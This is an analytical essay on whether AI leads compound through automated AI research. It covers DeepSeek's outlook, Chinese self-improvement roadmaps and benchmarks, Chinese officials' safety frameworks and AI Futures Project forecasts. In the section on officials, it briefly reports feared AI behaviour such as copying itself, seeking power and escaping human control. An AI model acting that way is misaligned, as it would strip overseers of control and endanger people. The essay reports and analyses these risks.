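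The figure of 20,000 is well below the 50,000 Hopper chips that DeepSeek reportedly owned in January 2025. Some of those were weaker versions, which count for less when the total is given in equivalents, and the reports of DeepSeek's purchases may have been wrong. Liang also had a reason to stress the shortage to investors, because it explains DeepSeek's lag without blaming its staff.

According to Huxiu's summary, Liang also attributes the talent gap to compute, because researchers with fewer chips get fewer chances to experiment. This is close to Anthropic's argument that more compute leads to better algorithms. Li (2026) reports in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* that Liang put China's overall lag at six to 18 months. Estimates from outside tests of public models in 2026 ranged from two to eight months.

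Liang expected AI companies to end up competing on cost, time and user experience, with few other differences between them, and he did not conclude that the leader would pull away. He thought Anthropic would soon lose the advantage over OpenAI and Google that it gained by moving first in coding agents. He also thought China would probably become the world's largest AI producer and sell AI more cheaply, as it does with many manufactured goods. DeepSeek plans to publish even its strongest models, and Liang told the investors that history would discard any company that tried to keep the benefits of AI for itself.

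These views are hard to hold all at once. If a model can develop its own successor, the company that owns the first such model gains something that a cheaper competitor lacks. Liang's position makes sense if advances after the singularity also spread quickly, or if DeepSeek expects to be only months late and thinks that months won't matter, but he did not explain which he meant.

### Scholars' scales of self-improvement

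Thirty-five Chinese researchers, some from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, published a roadmap called *The Last AI Built by Humans* in September 2026. They want to reduce the rising cost of developing advanced models, according to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* The roadmap ranks systems by how many decisions they make about their own improvement. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) describes the levels and reports how the researchers sorted 491 existing papers.

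| Level | What the AI does | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out upgrades that people designed | 75.4% (with level 2) |
| 2 | Finds its own weak spots and decides how to fix them | |
| 3 and 4 | Decides what to learn next and how to adapt after release | 18.7% |
| 5 | Redesigns the process of improvement itself | 5.9% |

The 5.9 per cent, or about 29 papers, shows what the papers are about, not what has worked. Sustained gains from one generation of models to the next are still an open problem. The paper expects the fastest progress in coding, because changes to software can be tested immediately, while feedback in robotics, science and medicine is slower and more expensive.

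The scale measures control, while the compounding argument is about speed. OpenAI, for example, sets its most serious threshold for automated research partly by speed, at the point where a generation of improvement takes a fifth as long as it did in 2024. A level 5 system could take years to redesign its own training, while a level 1 system carrying out human plans could make research several times as fast. A company that reaches level 5 has therefore not necessarily gained on its rivals. Even at that level, people under the roadmap can set the goals, protect the tests and veto a release.

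*递归自我改进：AI 已经走到了哪一步？* (2026), by the Chinese technology writer 王零壹, reviews research from around the world up to 21 November and sets a stricter test. A system improves itself only if a change carries over to its next task and the changed system can then make further improvements. Letting a model think longer about one problem fails the test because the model is the same afterwards. On a scale from L0, where people do the research with some help, to L4, a complete loop, 王 places most of the evidence at L2. At that level, an agent rewrites its own tools, memory and working procedures but not the underlying model.

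In AIDE², one of the experiments in the review, a research agent studied its own code, proposed a change, tested the new version on AI research tasks and let the accepted version run the next round. Over eight days without human help, it found seven improvements in a row, and the result matched or beat an agent that engineers had tuned by hand. Another system, ELITE, raised a coding agent's score on a hard software test from 60.0 to 85.6 per cent without changing the model. The evidence is thinner at L3, where a model changes its own parameters. One method raised a 27-billion-parameter model's score on new mathematics problems by 6.6 percentage points, but it either did not help small models or made them worse.

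The review's most relevant finding for a country short of chips is that, in one study, checking whether a change had helped took between 75 and 94 per cent of the total cost of self-improvement. A developer with a tenth of the chips can therefore check about a tenth as many changes. ELITE avoids some of this checking by comparing the code of several candidate versions and merging their best parts, without running each one on the test tasks. Two methods that did run the tests scored slightly higher, at 86.7 and 88.3 per cent, but took about nine and three times as long respectively. Methods like ELITE would help a follower more than the leader, if the follower learned of them at the same time.

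### AI that writes code for Huawei's chips

Chinese researchers have also begun to use AI to get more out of the chips they can buy. Every AI chip needs kernels, short programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, as fast as the hardware allows. New model designs and number formats keep creating a need for new ones. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which has a corresponding author at Huawei, says programmers can no longer write kernels by hand fast enough to keep up.

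In *AscendGYM*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute tested whether AI agents could take over work on kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips. They collected 48 kernels that real models run on these chips. For each of the 17 simplest, they gave agents a working version and up to 80 attempts to make it faster without changing its results.

About 70 per cent of the combinations of model and agent software averaged a speed-up of less than 1.2 times. Among the best, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code improved all 17 kernels and more than doubled the speed of seven. GPT-5.6 in OpenAI's Codex also improved all 17, by 1.69 times on average, but the same model in Claude Code averaged only 1.05 times. In a separate trial, a smaller OpenAI model did better at every budget when it started with five lessons from earlier runs, a modest example of the carry-over that 王 requires.

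Speeding up one kernel saves only part of a model's total computing time. One kernel in the test set takes up 8.77 per cent of the computing time in a small Alibaba model, so doubling its speed would save about 4.4 per cent. If agents could make every kernel 1.69 times as fast, the effect would be like having 69 per cent more Huawei chips, and a tenfold shortage of computing power would shrink to about sixfold. That assumes that the harder kernels could be sped up as much as the simple ones, and that American companies would gain nothing from using the same technique on their own chips.

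Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls the benchmark an ingredient for Chinese self-improvement. He argues in *Import AI 482* that it could narrow the gap between Chinese and Western chips and so weaken export controls. Liang's remarks suggest a limit to this effect. He expected Chinese chips to lose their reputation for poor software within a year, after which the only bottleneck would be how many chips factories could make.

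Awkwardly for Chinese developers, the two models best at improving Huawei's chips were American, and Anthropic refuses to serve Chinese-owned companies. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 came third. FrontierML, another test Clark describes, is closer to AI research as a whole. Agents get a small budget for computing and data and must produce a working model for each of 21 tasks.

| | Gain with $10 per task | Gain with $200 per task |
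|---|---|---|
| Human researcher | 56.0 points | 66.1 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.4 points | 58.8 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 25.5 points | 29.6 points |

Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model in the test. Increasing the budget twentyfold raised Opus's result by 13.4 points and Kimi's by 4.1. This suggests that a Chinese company automating its research with Chinese models would get less from each chip than an American company, on top of having fewer chips. That supports the premise that the leader has the better AI researcher. But Chinese companies may have stronger unreleased models, and results from a test with budgets of a few hundred dollars may not hold for a laboratory that spends millions.

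### The compounding argument in Chinese

American arguments about self-improvement reach Chinese readers. In August 2026 the columnist 余华莘 summarised Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* for the financial pages of Sina, a large news site. The column, *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究* (2026), concludes that early forms of recursive self-improvement have appeared. It is mostly about human survival and warns that safety measures lag far behind.

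In the December essay, the entrepreneur 祁瑞峰 argues that self-improvement may matter more to the renewed American lead than chips or distillation. Unlike most products, an AI model is also a tool for making the next one, so a lead in ability can gradually become a lead in the speed of research. If American companies also block distillation, less of their progress reaches China.

祁 expects AI research to eventually become a fully automated loop, because no company will keep doing by hand what a competitor does twice as efficiently with AI. Limited compute and diminishing returns would affect only how fast the loop runs. The essay describes two further pressures on China. Reinforcement learning for agents needs more and more compute because models must attempt long tasks repeatedly, and some American models now match Chinese ones on cost per completed task. 祁 still thinks China could lead where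 the data comes from factories, video platforms and robots.

Liang and 祁 had different evidence because Liang spoke in May, when Chinese models were catching up on most tests, while 祁 wrote after several strong American releases and METR's report on Anthropic. 祁, a Chinese technologist, draws the same conclusion about the mechanism from the American measurements as Anthropic does, without sharing the company's politics, but presents it as a worry and not as a finding.

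### Officials and the loss of control

Chinese officials write about self-improving AI mainly as a risk. Their language has become more specific each year, as the table shows. The table draws on *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) in The Straits Times, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) and jacquesthibs.

| Date | Document | Danger it describes |
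|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | First AI safety framework, under the Cyberspace Administration of China | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power |
| September 2025 | Expanded framework | The same, after a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence |
| 2026 | Newer framework | AI may show a self-accelerating trend |
| November 2026 | Article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory | In an "intelligence explosion", AI might form goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival |

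Matt Sheehan, an American specialist in Chinese AI policy, calls the *Qiushi* passage the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs cautions that some readers may take the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, that the article does not call for a slowdown, and that some Chinese readers understand the phrase as a looser "burst" of intelligence.

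China's leader, Xi Jinping, told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". In guidelines issued that May, regulators had already asked the makers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour, and said that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines apply to agents as products. An agent used only inside a laboratory to develop its owner's next model poses a different problem, because no user is present to overrule it.

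Officials also worry about the existing American lead. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. This concern does not depend on whether leads compound, because a country that is six months behind in cyberattack capability is at risk even if it later catches up.

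Diplomacy has so far produced few details. On 20 November 2026, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they wanted people to stay involved in military decisions. China's record of the meeting is short and adds little, jacquesthibs reports. At the United Nations in September, a Chinese diplomat had urged governments to be careful with military AI to avoid an arms race.

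### Whether China is racing

Beijing's plans suggest that it puts economic use first. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, launched an initiative called "AI Plus" to spread AI through science, industry, consumer life, public services and government. It aims for an adoption rate for smart devices and AI agents of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. If Beijing thought the first country to automate AI research would win everything, it would be more likely to set a target for research than for adoption.

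China also spreads its resources across many companies, which fits this reading. It has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to Bloomberg Intelligence figures that Thorbecke cites. Liang complained to investors that too many Chinese companies were building basic models, scattering and partly wasting the country's computing power. He thought two large companies and two small ones would be enough. A state in a hurry to reach general AI could already have forced companies to combine their efforts.

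People who see a race cite the Chinese companies' goals. DeepSeek treats its products as by-products of research on general AI, Zhipu wants a model that trains itself, and Alibaba's chief executive has said the goal is superintelligence. The DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu sees no way out of the arms race, and Anthropic cites Beijing's military ambitions and its spending on AI and chips.

Much of this evidence fits both views. Modest spending on frontier models could mean that China has chosen other priorities, or that it cannot get the chips. Liang's remarks favour the second explanation, at least for DeepSeek. He said the company believes larger models are better, has come nowhere near the point where extra size stops helping, and is held back only by computing power. If American chip controls ended, DeepSeek would probably build much bigger models.

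The state and the companies may also want different things. State investors supply enough of the money in Chinese AI to influence companies, but not enough to set all their goals. Officials' documents describe an intelligence explosion as something to prevent, while Luo and Wu present self-improvement as something to build. The Rundown AI concludes that it is unclear how much risk from self-improving AI China as a country would tolerate. The public record best fits the view that the state is not racing but several Chinese companies would like to. That could change quickly. If Beijing began concentrating chips in one project, told companies to stop publishing their strongest models, or moved leading researchers into secret work, that would be better evidence of a race than any speech.

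### What a follower's beliefs change

If a follower expects leads to compound, it should move chips from customers to research early; otherwise, it should do the opposite. Forethought's equations give a rough idea of how much this choice matters. Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and uses half for research. Both sides start with equally good models and fully automated researchers, neither copies the other, and the pace of research is proportional to compute raised to the power 0.6.

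| Follower's compute | Share used for research | Pace relative to the leader | Calendar lag after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 20% | 14% | 10.3 months |
| 10 units | 80% | 33% | 8.0 months |
| 50 units | 20% | 38% | 7.4 months |
| 50 units | 80% | 87% | 1.5 months |

With only ten units, a convinced follower ends the year about two months closer to the leader than a sceptical one. With 50 units, the difference is almost six months. A sceptical follower with 50 units does slightly better than a convinced one with ten. A change of mind in China would therefore achieve less under tight export controls than under loose ones.

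What a trailing company believes about AI also affects how much of its research it publishes. DeepSeek publishes its methods and models because Liang sees AI as a market large enough to share. If AI research compounds, publishing gives the leader improvements that a company with ten times the chips can use to greater effect. A Chinese company that accepted 祁's argument would therefore have good reason to stop publishing. Americans would then lose a source of ideas and could no longer see how far behind the company was.

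The sceptical choice has advantages if the lead doesn't compound. The sceptical follower has eight of its ten units for serving customers, earning money and spreading AI through its economy, while the believer has two. If copying stays cheap, the sceptic can let American companies pay for the expensive discoveries and adopt them a few months later. China could then gain more from AI than the US, even with slightly weaker models, which is close to the aim of AI Plus.

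A sceptical company's main difficulty is finding out in time that it was wrong. Suppose a follower six months behind decides to move its chips to research once it matches the leader's results nine months late. If the leader's pace doubles, the follower reaches that threshold after a year, when the gap equals a year and a half of progress at the old pace. If the leader becomes five times as fast, the follower reaches it after almost ten months, when the gap is three and three-quarter years on the same measure. Measurements from inside American laboratories, such as OpenAI's loss record or METR's estimate for Anthropic, would give a Chinese company an earlier warning than release dates.

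## The AI Futures Project's forecasts: how timing and speed change the answer

How much a follower loses by waiting for proof depends on when AI progress speeds up and how suddenly. Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project has forecast when AI will take over AI research, how fast progress will be after that, and when China could make its own advanced chips. Comparing these forecasts shows when the compounding-lead argument is stronger and when the fast-follower reply is.

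The group became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario that treats 2027 as the most likely year for AI to match human experts, although its authors' median dates were somewhat later. In the scenario, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises it, coding agents greatly speed up AI research in 2027, leading to superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, by early 2028. China steals the weights of the leading American model and stays nearly level.

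### Why five times the chips buys only a few months

The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* defends the scenario's disputed prediction that China stays three to six months behind through 2028 and never quite catches up. The project estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15 per cent, and it expected those shares to hold through 2027.

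America's fivefold advantage in chips is split among several companies, so it may not give any one of them a much longer lead. The project estimates that Google had about 15 per cent of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI 5 to 10 per cent and DeepSeek barely 1 per cent. In the scenario, the Chinese government gathers two thirds of the country's chips, or 10 per cent of the world total, in one national project by 2027. American companies keep competing with each other, and the leader has 15 to 20 per cent of the world total, only 1.5 to 2 times as much as the Chinese project.

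Forethought assumes that the pace of research is proportional to compute raised to the power 0.6. On that assumption, if both sides started level with fully automated researchers and neither copied the other, the Chinese national project would be about two and a half to four months behind after a year. DeepSeek alone, with 1 per cent of the world's chips compared with OpenAI's 5 to 10 per cent, would be seven to nine months behind.

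The forecast of a short lag has been more accurate than this explanation for it. In an August 2026 review of its predictions, the AI Futures Project noted that Beijing had apparently not merged the Chinese AI projects or made a major push for chips. Yet Chinese models were about seven months behind, close to the six months in the scenario. The project's second reason for a short lag, that methods leak quickly between companies, may explain more of it.

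Critics also objected that China has more talent, since it has four times America's population and produces twice as many doctorates in science and engineering. The project replied that even if AI multiplied the research workforce by 1,000, with every member as good as the best human researchers, progress would be only 25 times as fast, because experiments need chips. It argued that a two- to fourfold advantage in human talent would therefore make very little difference.

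The same numbers can support a different conclusion. If progress rises as a constant power of the workforce, that power is about 0.47, since 1,000^0.47 ≈ 25. Doubling the number of researchers would then increase progress by about 40 per cent, and quadrupling it by about 90 per cent. Those gains would offset much of a fivefold advantage in chips, which is worth a factor of about 2.1 in Greenblatt's formula. The project's argument is stronger for the period after automation, when AI systems do the research and the number of human researchers matters much less.

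### When China could make its own chips

The project does not expect Chinese chip factories to catch up in time for an intelligence explosion in 2027 or 2028. SMIC, China's main chipmaker, has lower yields and worse performance than TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the world's best chips. TSMC relies on extreme ultraviolet machines that only the Dutch company ASML has built.

If the US keeps enforcing its export controls poorly, the project thinks China may make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s. Firm enforcement, extended to more equipment and components, could delay Chinese independence until the late 2030s. These dates are the forecasters' judgments rather than calculated estimates, but they are specific enough to compare with the dates for AI.

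Energy follows a similar timetable. China can add electricity much more easily than the United States, but spare power is of little use to it while it is short of chips. The project expects the United States to find enough electricity through 2028 and is less confident about the 2030s. Almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls that lead fragile because grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition increasingly constrain new building.

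### Three milestones and a moving date

The group's AI Futures Model, published at the end of December 2025, divides AI development into three stages. AI first automates coding, then research taste (the judgment about which experiments to run), and an intelligence explosion follows. The forecasts use three milestones.

- **Automated Coder:** a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
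- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual work.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made the forecast dates more than a year earlier, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than the group expected. By November the forecasters had revised the dates again.

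| Forecast made in | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder in late 2029 | Automated Coder in early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 | Automated Coder in mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher probably in 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher probably in 2027 |

The dates for the Automated Coder are medians. In between, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a simple method based on "uplift", the number of times faster that AI makes programmers at leading companies. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

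months to Automated Coder = d · log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)),

where u is today's uplift, U is the uplift at which coding counts as automated, and d is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's median guesses were 2 for u, 20 for U and five months for d. That gives 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which from August 2026 means the spring of 2028.

Extrapolations from company revenue and from METR's time horizons gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same people guessed the inputs to all three methods, which weakens the agreement as evidence. They tried not to look at the results first, but acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views.

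In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's study of Anthropic that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast as before. This surprised them, because even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4 per cent chance to a figure that high by November. They now put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Their simple extrapolations have the Superhuman AI Researcher arriving between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The full model gives February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up.

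All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down.

Takeoff speed is more uncertain than the dates. *Agreements Have a Clock* reports the group's estimates of the time from Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI, with medians ranging from nine to 18 months and 90th percentiles from 3.6 to 15.5 years. So forecasters who expect a takeoff of about a year still give a one-in-ten chance that it will last several years or more.

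### Four cases

In the group's 2026 worked example, which Gan's model uses, the takeoff lasts 18 months, three times as long as a six-month Chinese lag. In the table, automated coding arrives either early (2028) or late (2035), and the takeoff lasts either one year or six years. "Weak" and "strict" refer to the enforcement of American chip controls.

| Case | Length of takeoff, compared with a six-month lag | Does China have its own chips in time? | Stronger argument |
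|---|---|---|---|
| Early and fast (2028–29) | Twice the lag | No | Compounding, in America's favour |
| Early and slow (2028–34) | 12 times the lag | Weak: partway through. Strict: no | Fast follower, unless strict controls hold |
| Late and fast (2035–36) | Twice the lag | Weak: yes, for years. Strict: no | Compounding, but China could be the leader |
| Late and slow (2035–41) | 12 times the lag | Weak: yes. Strict: partway through | Fast follower |

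The compounding argument is strongest if takeoff is early and fast. China would have to rely throughout on chips it already owns or can import or smuggle, and when America finished, China would be only about halfway through its own takeoff, measured in time. A longer lag would leave it even further from finishing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, which would be three quarters of a one-year takeoff.

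If automation comes early but the takeoff is slow, a six-month delay matters much less at any given moment, and followers have years to study each American advance. China's shortage of chips becomes the main issue. Chinese factories begin to relieve it before the takeoff ends if export controls are weak. If the controls are strict, America keeps its larger automated workforce throughout, and its lead could grow despite the slow progress.

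A late, fast takeoff also makes a small lead very valuable, but the US might not hold that lead. By 2035 China might have its own chips, more electricity and a larger manufacturing base. The project agrees that China would be in a strong position if an intelligence explosion came in the 2030s. If automation rewards the leader, Washington would then have reason to worry.

If takeoff came late and slowly, the follower would have time both to copy software and to build hardware. National differences in energy, factories and the spread of AI through the economy would also have years to take effect.

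Speed therefore determines how much a lead of a few months matters, while the date affects who is likely to have it. An early date favours America, which already has the chips, because a chip industry takes many years to build and nobody can speed it up much in response to a surprise. A late date removes that advantage without guaranteeing China one, since America can use the extra years too.

Early automation has a drawback for the United States because its companies are not ready to protect their secrets. The AI Futures Project's scenario had predicted security good enough to stop organised criminals and disloyal staff, but in August the project judged that OpenAI and Anthropic had not reached that level. In November Lifland and colleagues thought that China could probably steal the recipe for training a Superhuman AI Researcher built in the near future, and maybe its weights. If automation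 came early, such a theft would narrow the American lead, at least for a time.

A longer takeoff helps the follower less if most of the progress comes near the end. If progress were steady, a follower six months behind would lack a third of the leader's gains at the end of an 18-month takeoff and a twelfth at the end of a six-year one. Under Gan's equation for the leader, the same follower would lack 71 per cent at the end of an 18-month takeoff and 60 per cent at the end of a 36-month one. The "slow" cases in the table therefore favour the follower only if progress is also fairly even.

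A deliberate slowdown can move the world from an early case to a late one. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a recommended plan published in July 2026, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project's chip forecasts suggest that China could have its own advanced chips by then even under strict controls, so the United States would give up much of its present advantage in exchange for safety. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States could probably slow down without giving up too much of its lead, because its real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, not being a few months ahead in research. This argument is more convincing for a delay of a year or two than for a delay of ten years.

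### How the group's forecasts have fared

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at about 65 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*, and by August it had raised the estimate to 70 to 90 per cent. The average combines very different measures. AI's effect on the speed of research was far behind the others, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of how large that effect was at the start. Three months later, after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's effect on the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Better measurement contributed a lot to this reversal, as did faster progress.

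The group still considers 12 per cent a reasonable estimate of China's share of the world's compute. The scenario was most wrong about how prominent an issue AI would become for the public.

The changes in the forecasts matter more here than the errors. In December 2025, Lifland's median date for automated coding was early 2032, by which time China could have its own chips if controls were weak. Eleven months later, Lifland expected a more advanced milestone in 2027, well before any of the group's dates for Chinese chips. Lifland's best guess had moved from the late cases towards the early ones, although the estimated progress of Chinese chipmaking had not changed.

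Other forecasters have mostly been too cautious as well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months typically took six to 18. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, found in March that January's predictions about software engineering for all of 2026 already looked much too conservative.

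This record is a reason to take early dates seriously. It is weaker evidence about takeoff speed, because nobody has yet observed the period between automated coding and AI that outperforms experts at everything.

### Reasons to expect a slower takeoff

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that the November update went too far. METR measured progress in automating AI research, but an automated AI researcher might still lack the data to master medicine, business or war. METR's report gives anyone who already expected that obstacle no reason to change their mind. If Tadepalli is right, automation could come early but the takeoff could still be slow.

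Tadepalli also doubts the size of the current speed-up. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff reported that AI made their work up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that if the gain were even sevenfold, the company should prefer losing 98 per cent of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI put a similar choice to its staff, and the median researcher would give up 40 per cent of the team's headcount, or 30 per cent of its compute, to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. That implies that researchers work about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12 per cent. This comparison leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed, and Tadepalli expects the true effect to be somewhat larger.

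Google DeepMind provides a more direct test of whether leads compound. Tadepalli had thought it was out of the race because the better internal models at OpenAI and Anthropic would keep them ahead. Within about six months, Google's new Gemini models had largely closed the gap between publicly released models. This is evidence that an early start in automated research does not yet lock in a lead. But the recovery also fits the AI Futures Project's view that compute decides the race. Google may have more chips than any other AI company, so a Chinese company cannot count on catching up the same way.

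Other forecasters' views are closer to the group's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under half, and warns that small differences in how fast an exponential accelerates can shift the date a lot. He also reports that Paul Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon. In 2014, Christiano held that AI could give someone a decisive advantage only if change were very fast.

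Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* explains the case for a much slower takeoff. In this scenario, a shortage of compute holds back research, while regulations and the time it takes to build factories hold back automation of the economy. Over decades, AI repeatedly gets a little better, automates a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and uses the result to improve again.

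Supporters of the scenario reply that better researchers get more out of the same chips. About half of AI's progress since 2020 came from algorithms, so if algorithmic progress went ten times as fast and compute stopped growing, overall progress would still be about five times as fast. This reply addresses the first bottleneck but not the second, since a country could have superhuman researchers for some time before it had many new factories. Halstead, however, thinks a takeoff of more than five years becomes quite unlikely once AI also speeds up chip design and production.

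### Whether adoption matters more than the frontier

Some scholars think the race to automate research matters less than how AI spreads through the economy. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, change the balance of power as they spread through an economy over decades. Ding says America overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century largely because it trained enough engineers to use new machinery widely, not because it dominated the newest industries. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect AI's economic effects to take decades. Electric motors brought factories little benefit until owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them.

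Chinese policy, which sets targets for adoption under AI Plus, is closer to this view. Kyle Chan said in written testimony to a US House committee that artificial general intelligence is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. JPMorganChase describes the US as betting on frontier capability and China as betting on adoption, scale and AI in physical systems. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* adds that Chinese developers compete in other areas partly because industry constraints leave them little choice.

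It is less clear that China is winning on adoption. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* says that DeepSeek's models have reached 260 hospitals across nearly every Chinese province, and that the West is far behind. But the number of hospitals doesn't measure how much the models improve their work. Ding has argued elsewhere that China is worse at spreading new technologies through its economy than at inventing them, which would make an adoption race less favourable to Beijing than its plans suggest.

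People who expect a fast takeoff reply that AI able to do any white-collar job could do much of the work of adoption itself, including the kind of redesign of offices and procedures that delayed the benefits of electricity. They add that some uses need very little adoption. To break into a rival's networks, for example, a government needs one very good model and enough chips rather than a million trained engineers.

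Parrack adds that wide adoption itself depends on compute. If the models are equally efficient, nine times the compute could support nine times as many AI workers in offices or the army. So while China is short of chips, it would struggle to adopt AI more widely than a country that tried equally hard. It would have a better chance if takeoff were slow enough for Chinese chip production to grow, or if the US spent its compute on the next model and made little use of the current one.
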